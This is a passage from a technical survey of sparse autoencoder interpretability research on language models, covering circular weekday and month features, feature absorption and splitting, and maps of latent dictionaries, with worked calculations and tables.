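We should run such a test on the model's own activations as well as on the latents, because training for sparsity tends to make latents mutually exclusive. The ten latents in the toy experiment divided a smooth circle into pieces, although the data had no such divisions. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of plotting the weekdays using three latents. Projecting the model's activations onto the subspace spanned by the latents' decoder directions preserved the original shape better than plotting the latent values or the partial reconstructions.

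### A hub that looks like "Tuesday"

Clarke and colleagues also found a weekday cluster in GPT-2 small, using co-occurrence instead of decoder similarity. It has eight latents from layer 0, one for each day and a hub that links them. When they ran PCA on the latent values, the days formed a ring in calendar order on the second and third components. The distance from the centre reflects how strongly a day's latent fires, and the Friday latent fires more strongly on "Friday" than on "Fri".

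The plot has several concentric rings because GPT-2 includes the space before a word in the word's token, so "Monday" after a space and "Monday" directly after a bracket are different tokens. Full names with a leading space form the outer ring, names without one form the middle ring, and the innermost ring includes abbreviations. The hub latent separates the middle ring from the others. When a day's name has no leading space, the hub and the latent for that day are about equally active.

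On its own, the hub looks like another latent for "Tuesday", because "Tuesday" activates it most. A researcher who labelled each latent separately would probably record two latents for Tuesday and none for the missing space. Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs that distinguish "ise" from "ize" spellings, and "German" from "Germans". A hub in a cluster for a polysemous word could likewise mark a property of the spelling unrelated to the word's senses.

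The month cluster has the same structure, with a hub for names that lack a leading space, but it has no latent for May. The SAE has a latent that appears to represent May, but that latent doesn't belong to any cluster. Clarke and colleagues do not explain why.

One conjecture is that the verb "may" is responsible. Suppose that a typical month latent and the hub each fire on 1,000 tokens and share 100. Their Jaccard similarity is 100/1,900, or 0.053. If the latent for May also fired on 4,000 uses of the verb, its similarity to the hub would drop to 100/5,900, or 0.017, which could be below the cut-off. However, lower-case "may" is a different token from "May", so the latent would have to fire on both, or on capitalised uses of the verb such as "May I come in?". Alternatively, the hub might rarely fire on "May". Listing the sentences that activate the May latent would show whether it also fires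 on the verb.

### When PCA draws a ring

As the example of three exclusive latents showed, sparsity alone can produce the corners of a plot, but it cannot put seven days in order. If each weekday latent is 1 on its own day and 0 on the others, and all days are equally common, the covariance matrix has six eigenvalues of 1/7 and one of 0.

The six directions have equal variance, so sampling noise determines which two appear in a PCA plot. Those two account for only a third of the variance. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, not counting rotations and mirror images, and exclusive latents make no arrangement more likely than another.

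The result changes if the covariance of two latents depends only on how far apart their days are in the week. Write c_0 for the variance of each latent and c_d for the covariance of latents whose days are d apart, counting the shorter way round. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. Its eigenvectors are waves around the week, with k full cycles per week:

$$v_j = \cos\frac{2\pi kj}{7} \quad\text{or}\quad v_j = \sin\frac{2\pi kj}{7}$$

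$$\lambda_k = c_0 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{3} c_d \cos\frac{2\pi kd}{7}$$

The values of a wave d days before and d days after day j add up to its value at day j times a constant, because cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) = 2 cos x cos y. Multiplying by the covariance matrix therefore rescales the wave without changing its shape.

For each k from 1 to 3, the sine and the cosine have the same eigenvalue. If the pair for k = 1 has the largest eigenvalue, a PCA plot shows one against the other, with day j at an angle of 2πj/7, so the days form a circle in calendar order.

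We can get this pattern by letting each latent also fire on the days before and after its own, with a smaller value s. The eigenvalues become

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{7}\Big(1 + 2s\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7}\Big)^2$$

| Value on neighbouring days, s | Share of variance, one cycle per week | Two cycles | Three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 26% | 7% |
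| 0.5 | 81% | 19% | 0.3% |

Clarke and colleagues describe each day's latent as firing only on that day. If this were exactly true, the chance of getting the calendar order would be about 1 in 360. The latents are more likely to be weakly active on neighbouring days, which is enough to rank the calendar order first, given enough data. A table of each latent's average value on each day would confirm this weak activity.

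In the reconstructions that Engels and colleagues plot, the circle can also come from neighbouring days having similar decoder directions, even if their latents never fire together. If each day activates only its own latent, its point lies along that latent's decoder direction. When the cosines between these directions depend only on the distance between the days, the same calculation gives a ring.

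In either case, the ring shows that neighbouring days have similar representations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that the principal components of static word vectors for the months are sine and cosine waves if how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. A ring can therefore arise from patterns in text, whether or not a model uses it.

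### Changing the answer by moving the day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday prompts correct | Month prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

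GPT-2 has circular features for weekdays and months but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so a model can have these features without being able to use them for that arithmetic.

For Llama and Mistral, the experiment used a trained probe, a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle, where each day has its own angle. To change Monday to Thursday, the experiment moved the activation to Thursday's point and replaced everything else in it with the average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to determine the day, it should answer as though the prompt had contained Thursday.

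They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured how much each one changed the difference between the scores of the old and new answers. In early layers, moving the point worked almost as well as replacing the token's entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and concluded from the answers that the angle encodes the day.

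However, this kind of probe might fit a circle with the days in scrambled order nearly as well as one in calendar order, because the average activations for seven days span at most six dimensions and the probe can use five. Moving a point on the scrambled circle could also change the answer. Repeating the experiment with scrambled days would show how much the calendar order matters.

A second experiment is less open to this objection because it restricts the probe to the plane from the Mistral SAE's weekday cluster. At layer 8, moving the point in this plane changed the average score difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the original probe (lower is better). When both layer-8 probes were applied at layer 6, the SAE-based one still reached −2.32, while the original had almost no effect, at 0.03. The SAE's plane therefore contains day information that the model uses, and the SAE found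 this plane without any day labels.

### Rotation or addition?

These interventions change which day the model starts from, but they do not show that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. Seven days after any weekday is the same weekday, which should be easy for a method based on rotation, but Mistral got all seven of these prompts wrong. When the prompts added twelve months instead, it got only one of twelve wrong.

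Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation in a later model, Llama 3.1 8B. The circle is present at the token that names the month or day. The model combines this information with the number of months or days at the last token, in layer 18. The researchers found no circle for the answer in that layer, and could not reliably find one at that token until layers 22 to 25.

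Instead, the model seems to do ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To test this, Feucht and colleagues identified the part of the activation that carries the answer and copied it from month prompts into addition prompts. The model gave the expected sum, such as 14 (they also counted 114), in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Prompts with the sums 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" to a month prompt, made the model answer February about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

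They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that carry out much of the calculation for weekdays, months, hours and plain addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. This calculation involves circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12.

The two sets of results are compatible because a model can read the day from a circle and then calculate with it in another form. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, though, so Mistral and the earlier Llama may work differently.

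### Between Monday and Tuesday

If positions between the days on the circle have meaning, this affects both how the strict definition of an irreducible feature applies and how to interpret points between word senses. Engels and colleagues tested this with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They found that in layer 30 of Mistral, early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next, and took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

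Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

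They also moved the activation around the ring in small equal steps at layer 2. The model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days. This pattern of sensitivity suggests seven separate states, but the evidence is limited because part of the pattern comes from the output scores for the day names themselves, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations that a model normally produces.

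In another experiment, prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" expressed different degrees of certainty about the day. As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved inwards along the spoke for one of them instead of around the ring towards the other. At an even split, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

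This is relevant to the points between the corners in the "how" plot. If the model represented uncertainty about "how" in the same way, an uncertain use would lie closer to the centre but still towards one corner. A point halfway between two corners would need another explanation. However, the two cases differ in many ways. For example, the weekday prompts state the uncertainty explicitly, and Gupta and colleagues measured the model's activations at the end of the sentence, not latent values at an ambiguous word.

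Finally, they collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary text that end in a weekday. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. To remove this shift, they put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter within a day then fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

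These excerpts could not show other words that belong between the days. Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral's weekday cluster, and "winter" between December and January in the month cluster, so at least some of the gaps contain words whose meanings fit there. Measuring the model's sensitivity around "weekend" would help show whether it is an eighth separate state or part of a continuous stretch from Saturday to Sunday.

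## "Short": how splitting and absorption change the group of latents

In GPT-2's weekday cluster, each day had its own latent and the only extra latent was the hub, so there was one more latent than there were days. Counting latents would also show how many senses a word has if an SAE gave each sense exactly one latent, but training tends to prevent this. A general latent can fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover (feature absorption), and several narrow latents can replace a broad one (feature splitting).

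### A latent that skips one word

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied absorption through spelling, because a word's first letter is never in doubt. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list words with their first letters and end with a word whose letter is missing. They also trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word, which gave them directions such as "starts with S" to compare with the latents.

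In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. It does this fairly well (F1 of 0.81), but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to the word in its various spellings, such as "SHORT", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds roughly as much of the probe's direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does when it fires.

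To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered it by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After they took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent has therefore absorbed the information about the first letter. Someone looking only at the words that activate latent 6510 would have no reason to suspect a gap.

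### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose the features "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" have directions a and b, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation for "short" is then a + b. An SAE with one latent per feature needs both latents to reconstruct it, and their values add up to 2.

Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can lower this total without any loss of accuracy. Let the "short" latent add b + δa instead of b, and let the encoder of the "starts with S" latent subtract δ times the strength of b. Here δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the "starts with S" latent has a value of 1 − δ and the "short" latent a value of 1, and the reconstruction is still exact:

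$$(1-\delta)\,a + (b+\delta a) = a + b$$

The latent values don't change on other words that start with S. If "short" makes up a fraction p of all tokens, the average sum of latent values falls by pδ. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short" but still activates on every other word that starts with S.

The proof allows the direction b + δa to grow longer than 1, which trainers usually prevent. If its length is held at 1, the "short" latent must have a value of √(1 + δ²) to make the same contribution. The latents' values on "short" then add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. The incentive to absorb is smaller than in the proof but remains at every δ.

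TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their active latents to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues confirmed in a toy experiment that a TopK SAE learns the same pattern.

Other toy experiments show when absorption is only partial. When the general and specific features both had a strength of 1, the general latent fired at 0.22. It did not fire when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75 and the specific feature's stayed at 1. Absorption also weakened when the specific feature sometimes appeared without the general one. If this happened 5% of the time, the general latent still fired at 0.67 when both features were present.

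### How often it happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues found the latent or latents that best detect each letter. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 greater than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

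They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rate is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the general latent still fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

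*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) used a later version of the test. The lowest rate among three common types of SAE for GPT-2 small was 21.4%, and the rate for an SAE for Mistral 7B was 17.0%. These rates may not apply to senses, though. A word always has the same first letter, which may make first letters an unusually favourable case.

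### A word latent that looks like a finance latent

Absorption is strongest when the specific feature never occurs without the general one. A latent that fires only on "bank" in the river sense meets this condition, so it could absorb the direction of a word latent that should fire on every "bank". A latent for rivers does not meet it, because it also fires on "stream" and "fishing", often where the word "bank" is absent.

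In the earlier "bank" example, suppose the river latent responds only to "bank" and has absorbed the word direction, and that the three original directions are at right angles to each other. The table gives the latent values before and after absorption.

| Sentence | Finance, river, word before | Finance, river, word after |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a cheque into the bank | 3, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Met at the bank | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.58, 0.5 |
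| Fished from the bank | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 3.16, 0 |

The reconstructions are identical in the two cases, so the difference is entirely in the autoencoder. But the word latent now activates at 1 for the cheque, 0.5 for the ambiguous sentence and 0 for the fishing trip, as a weaker finance latent would. Anyone labelling the latents by their examples would probably label two as finance and one as rivers.

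Before absorption, the word latent was constant, so subtracting the average removed it from the PCA plot. After absorption it varies, so it contributes to the first component, on the finance side. The distance between the latent lists for the cheque and the fishing trip also rises from 4.24 to 4.47, although their reconstructions are no further apart.

Clustering by co-occurrence could even leave the river latent out of the group. Before absorption, the word latent fires on every river use, which links the river latent to the rest of the group. After full absorption, the word and river latents never fire together on a clear river use, and their Jaccard similarity drops to nearly 0. Clarke and colleagues suspected something similar when the latent for "one" was missing from their cluster of number words. To look for the problem, one can train a probe to detect "bank" in any sense and check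 for uses, such as the fishing trip, where the probe responds but the word latent doesn't.

### Splitting and missing senses

Splitting increases the number of latents, as when separate savings and loans latents replace one for finance. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for a lower-case "l". They detect such pairs by checking whether a classifier improves when it can use one more latent. A second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 for "L" but hardly at all for "N". The two "L" latents together still detect the letter, but someone counting latents would infer two meanings where there is one.

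Widening an SAE can also add latents for things that a narrower one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by copying latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones, a method called stitching. A copied latent is novel if it improves the reconstruction, and duplicates something the narrower SAE already has if it makes the reconstruction worse. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 small the paper treated a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the narrower SAE.

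Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a narrower SAE with 768 latents. One of these 657 fires on "make sure". On tokens where it fires, the narrower SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other tokens. That gap is twice as large as the wider SAE's, whose errors were 2.52 and 2.23. A narrow SAE could lack a latent for a rare sense of a word in the same way.

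The cosine threshold may overstate how many latents are novel. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the narrower SAE contained all three.

### "Einstein" in parts

Leask and colleagues found many latents that do seem to be combinations. Sparsity favours these for the same reason it favours a single "red circle" latent over separate latents for colour and shape. To take such combinations apart, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a rugby latent included sport, Ireland and words starting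 with "R". We would expect to see parts for initial letters if these latents had absorbed spelling, as the "short" latent did.

Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's own description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The wrong options came from random latents, so recognising the general topic was often enough to pick the right one. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

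A sense latent could be a combination of this kind. For example, a wide SAE might have one latent for "space" in the astronomical sense, where a narrower SAE combines a latent for the word with one for astronomy. The astronomy latent would also fire on "orbit" and "telescope", much as Arora and colleagues found that "tie" and "trousers" shared a clothing atom. The size of the group for "space" then depends on whether the researcher includes such shared latents. Running a meta-SAE on the group would show whether its members share a component for the word.

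Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible units, and they advise researchers to choose a width that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### General latents that return

Peng and colleagues give a more optimistic account, in which indivisible features exist and SAEs recover more of them as they get wider, starting with the most common. About 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072. They explain splitting as an intermediate stage. If an SAE has one latent for pets, it learns a general pet latent. With two, it learns one for dogs and one for cats, each including the pet direction, and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn one for pets in general, one for dogs and one for cats.

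Their example of words starting with "a" follows this pattern. The general latent fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" in an SAE with 512 latents, 24% in one with 2,048, and 95% in one with 131,072.

They also describe a latent that mixes meanings of "transform" in an SAE with 4,096 latents. It fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* film franchise. In the largest SAE, separate latents respond to the word, the franchise, the electrical device and combinations of geometric operations. A text about whether autobots are stronger than decepticons activates the latent for the franchise but not the one for the word. Here a wider SAE brings the number of latents closer to the number of meanings, although some of these meanings belong to different words.

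The disagreement with Leask and colleagues may have as much to do with sparsity as with width. The GPT-2 SAEs they compared had an L0 between 35 and 44 at every width, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as their SAEs got wider. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest, the general latent for "a" no longer disappeared at intermediate widths.

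The theories also differ on how strong the specific feature can be. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the general and specific features are equally strong, whereas Peng and colleagues allow the specific one to be stronger. If "starts with S" has a strength of 0.75 and "short" a strength of 1, full absorption adds too much of the first direction, and the general latent would need a value of −0.25 to correct it. Latents cannot be negative, so absorption reduces accuracy in this case. Measuring how these strengths vary in real activations would help settle how much absorption to expect. Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, so we don't yet know whether general latents also return in SAEs trained on activations at individual words.

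### Covering a circle

A feature with more than one dimension can occupy many latents even if nothing in it is general or specific. Dalili and Mahdavi show this with a covering argument. Suppose a feature of strength t fills part of a d-dimensional subspace, and an SAE may use at most k latents at once to reconstruct it with an error of at most ε. If k is smaller than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

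$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where C doesn't depend on the error. If k is at least d, then d directions suffice, provided that latents can be negative.

The weekday circle can be idealised as a circle of radius 1. If only one latent can fire at a time, the smallest possible error in reconstructing a point on this circle is sin φ, where φ is the angle between the point and the nearest latent's direction. To keep the error at or below 0.1, every point must be within 5.74 degrees of a direction. Each direction then covers 11.5 degrees, so the circle needs 32 of them. An error limit of 0.05 requires 63 directions, and a sphere of the same radius requires at least 399 for a limit of 0.1.

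If two neighbouring latents can fire together, three evenly spaced directions reproduce every point on the circle exactly. But using more directions can still lower an SAE's L1 penalty, as the table shows.

| Evenly spaced directions | Largest error with one latent active | Largest sum of values with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
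| 32 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With three directions, a point midway between two of them needs both latents at 1, for a total of 2. With eight, the total is only 1.08. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the penalty alone favours the extra latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this holds more generally for features spread evenly over a sphere of any dimension. If the penalty isn't too large, adding a direction lowers the loss even when the SAE already has enough to reconstruct the feature. The proof assumes the best possible latent values and doesn't cover TopK.

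If the uses of a word form a continuous range, as some psychologists propose, the number of latents could reflect the permitted error and the penalty. Eight latents around one continuous feature would look like eight clusters, and each might get a plausible label.

### Many latents for one shape

Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B represent continuous concepts such as colours, temperatures, years and weekdays. They distinguish three possibilities. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the concept's whole shape and fires at every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own region of the shape, and hardly any fire together. In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small set accounts for the shape.

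Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types on layer 19, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions and between 64 and 256 active latents. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If an SAE had captured a two-dimensional shape, a few latents would explain nearly all the variance that the SAE could explain. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the first few latents. They conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime.

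The standard is slightly too demanding, because latents cannot be negative, so a circle around the origin needs three of them instead of two. But one extra latent doesn't explain why the curve levels off so late. The average over concepts and SAE types could still hide individual cases that come close to capture.

In the synthetic data, the SAE captured shapes best when it used about four latents at once. With fewer, the shapes shattered. In Llama, some of the overlapping latents for years fired on years with the same last digit, and others fired on particular decades.

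The links between latents in the Ising model can help distinguish these cases. If all the links in a group are positive, its latents fire together, as in capture. Strong negative links suggest that the latents divide up a shape, and a mixture of signs suggests dilution. Negative links alone don't show whether a group divides one continuous feature or contains several separate senses, because latents for separate senses would also exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern.

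### Making the group the unit

One alternative is to build the groups into the autoencoder. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) is block-sparse, meaning that it switches whole blocks of directions on or off. For each token, it keeps the blocks with the strongest response. The values within an active block can be positive or negative, so two directions in a single block can represent a whole circle. A penalty also reduces the number of dimensions each block uses.

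Their SASA for GPT-2 small has 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active on each token. They compared it with TopK SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs (which apply the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka SAEs (which train several nested widths at once). All four had 24,576 directions and a target of 120 active values. The middle column gives the best result from the three SAEs on each measure.

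| Measure | Best of the three other SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption for concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Prediction quality kept | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The families are sets such as weekdays, countries and colours. SASA reduces absorption but reconstructs less well, and its blocks are harder to describe, probably because each contains several related values.

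Some of SASA's advantage may come from the way the comparison was set up. To identify a member of a family, such as the weekday in a sentence, a classifier could use either one SASA block or up to six ordinary latents. But Dalili and Mahdavi chose those latents for detecting the whole family. A latent that fires on every weekday does this well but can't help tell Monday from Thursday, whereas six latents for six different days would be enough to identify all seven. The family absorption score also favors larger blocks, because it treats a whole block as one unit. With two directions per block, the score was 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. First-letter absorption depends less on block size because it was scored on individual directions. Its average version was 11.3% with six directions per block and 13.9% with two, compared with 25.3% for BatchTopK.

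In Mistral 7B, a single block contained all twelve months arranged in a ring, while the ordinary SAE spread them over many latents. In prompts where a month name was expected, removing the part of the activation in that block's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. The block therefore affects the model's predictions, although other parts of the activation also contribute.

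Counting blocks still doesn't show how many senses a word has. One block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, and a PCA plot of its six values shows them in different regions. A block for "bank" might hold both the financial and the river sense. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that learning a subspace doesn't provide meaningful axes within it, so the researcher would still have to use the points inside the block to decide how many senses there are.

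## Maps of a whole dictionary: why latents for one word lie near each other

The plots so far show a few latents chosen in advance, while a map of a whole dictionary shows thousands at once, so readers can look up "bank" and see which other latents lie nearby. Anthropic published such a map in 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*. It shows the 4,096 latents of one SAE and the 512 of a narrower one in the same plane. A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* mapped latents from Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* reproduces the area around "inner conflict", where latents with related meanings form groups.

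In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) point out that such neighbourhoods don't fit the toy model by Elhage and colleagues, in which features spread out until they are nearly at right angles. A latent's place on a map depends on the angles between its decoder direction and the others, and on the method used to flatten the dictionary. Either can place two latents for the same word near each other.

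### Word length and analogies

Li and colleagues first looked for analogies like the one that links "king", "man", "woman" and "queen". If a single direction leads from a country to its capital, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. The four points then form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the steps differ in length. The researchers computed the differences between pairs of decoder directions in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and clustered them, expecting one cluster per relation, but found mostly noise.

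To find out why, they examined the model's own activations in its earliest layer, using word pairs with known relations. The parallelograms were poor there too. The differences between words varied most along a direction that mainly reflected word length, which has nothing to do with capital cities.

A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the step from country to capital adds 1 along one axis, and each letter of a word adds 0.3 along another. Vienna is one letter shorter than Austria, so the first step is (1, −0.3). Bern is seven letters shorter than Switzerland, so the second is (1, −2.1). The two steps are 48 degrees apart even though the relation is the same, and they become parallel if we drop the second axis.

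Li and colleagues removed such directions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which takes labelled groups and finds the directions along which they differ most relative to the spread within each group. After this projection, steps for the same relation lined up much better. We should expect some improvement because LDA selects directions that make the labelled groups compact, so the fairest test would use word pairs that were not used to fit LDA. The paper's abstract also attributes the parallelograms to the SAE's dictionary, but the successful demonstration used activations.

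### A direction for the word itself

Word identity can affect a map of senses much as word length affects analogies. The following toy model has three latents, one for "bank" in finance, one for "bank" at a river and one for "loan". Each decoder direction combines a direction for the word, with a squared weight of 0.6, and a direction for the topic, with a squared weight of 0.4:

$$d_1 = \sqrt{0.6}\,w_{\text{bank}} + \sqrt{0.4}\,t_{\text{finance}}$$

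$$d_2 = \sqrt{0.6}\,w_{\text{bank}} + \sqrt{0.4}\,t_{\text{river}}$$

$$d_3 = \sqrt{0.6}\,w_{\text{loan}} + \sqrt{0.4}\,t_{\text{finance}}$$

If all the word and topic directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between two latents is the squared weight of the word or topic direction they share. The table also shows the cosines after we remove the word directions.

| Pair of latents | Original cosine | Without the "bank" direction | Without both word directions |
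|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "bank" (finance) and "loan" | 0.4 | 0.63 | 1 |

In the original space, the finance latent's nearest neighbour is the other latent for "bank". Once the word directions are removed, its nearest neighbour is a latent for "loan". The same dictionary can therefore produce a map arranged by spelling or by topic, depending on whether the word directions are removed first. If the word's squared weight were below 0.5, the map would be arranged by topic even without this step.

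LDA could produce either map, depending on how we label the latents. If we label them by topic, LDA treats differences between words as noise and suppresses them. If we label them by word, it suppresses differences between topics, which draws the two senses of "bank" together.

PCA on the latents for a single word has a similar effect, because subtracting their average removes the word direction they share. The average of all 16,000 latents in a dictionary contains hardly any of the "bank" direction, so subtracting it leaves that direction almost unchanged in the latents for "bank". So two latents can be close together on the map of the dictionary but at opposite ends of the plot for their own word.

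The weight of 0.6 is invented, and real latents may share less. But latents for the same word can be close. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, two latents that both respond to "the" have a cosine of 0.83.

### Firing in the same documents

Li and colleagues also tested whether latents that fire together lie near each other. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of the about 16,000 latents in a layer 12 SAE with an L0 of 41 had values above 1. They counted two latents as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, whereas Clarke and colleagues had required both to fire on the same token.

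The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{c - ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}}$$

Here a and b are the fractions of blocks in which the first and second latents fire, and c is the fraction in which both fire. If the latents fire independently, c equals ab, so phi is 0 however often they fire, whereas their Jaccard similarity depends on how often they fire.

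They used these scores, and no information about decoder directions, to divide the latents into a few large groups, which they call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

They then compared the lobes with the decoder directions. Clusters based on cosines alone agreed with the lobes better than shuffled clusters did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted a latent's lobe from its direction beat one trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the link is. With 16,000 points, even a correlation of 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero.

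Lobes are also much too coarse to separate word senses, since both latents for "bank" could belong to the same lobe. Comparing individual neighbours is more relevant, and it showed that latents with similar directions tended to fire in the same blocks, though less so in layer 0 than in layer 12. The toy model would produce this pattern if word directions have more weight in early layers and topic directions have more weight in later ones. The neighbours of a "bank" latent in layer 0 would then include latents for other spellings and senses of the word, which need not appear in the same documents.

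Latents that fire together on a single input can point in very different directions. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) describes a dictionary for images with a group of directions for each concept. Members of a group often fired together, yet they were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of −0.056 within groups and 0.000 between groups. This makes sense because two latents that combine on one input cover more variation if they point in different directions. Two latents that fire on different words of the same document aren't combined in this way, so they can be similar.

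Bhalla and colleagues found that their nine latents for colours, days and temperatures did not group by cosine similarity. They conclude that latents belong to a group because they fire together, not because of the directions they point in. This is compatible with the lobes, which are averages over thousands of latents and can have a clear location even if cosine similarity identifies few individual groups.

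### How close the neighbours are

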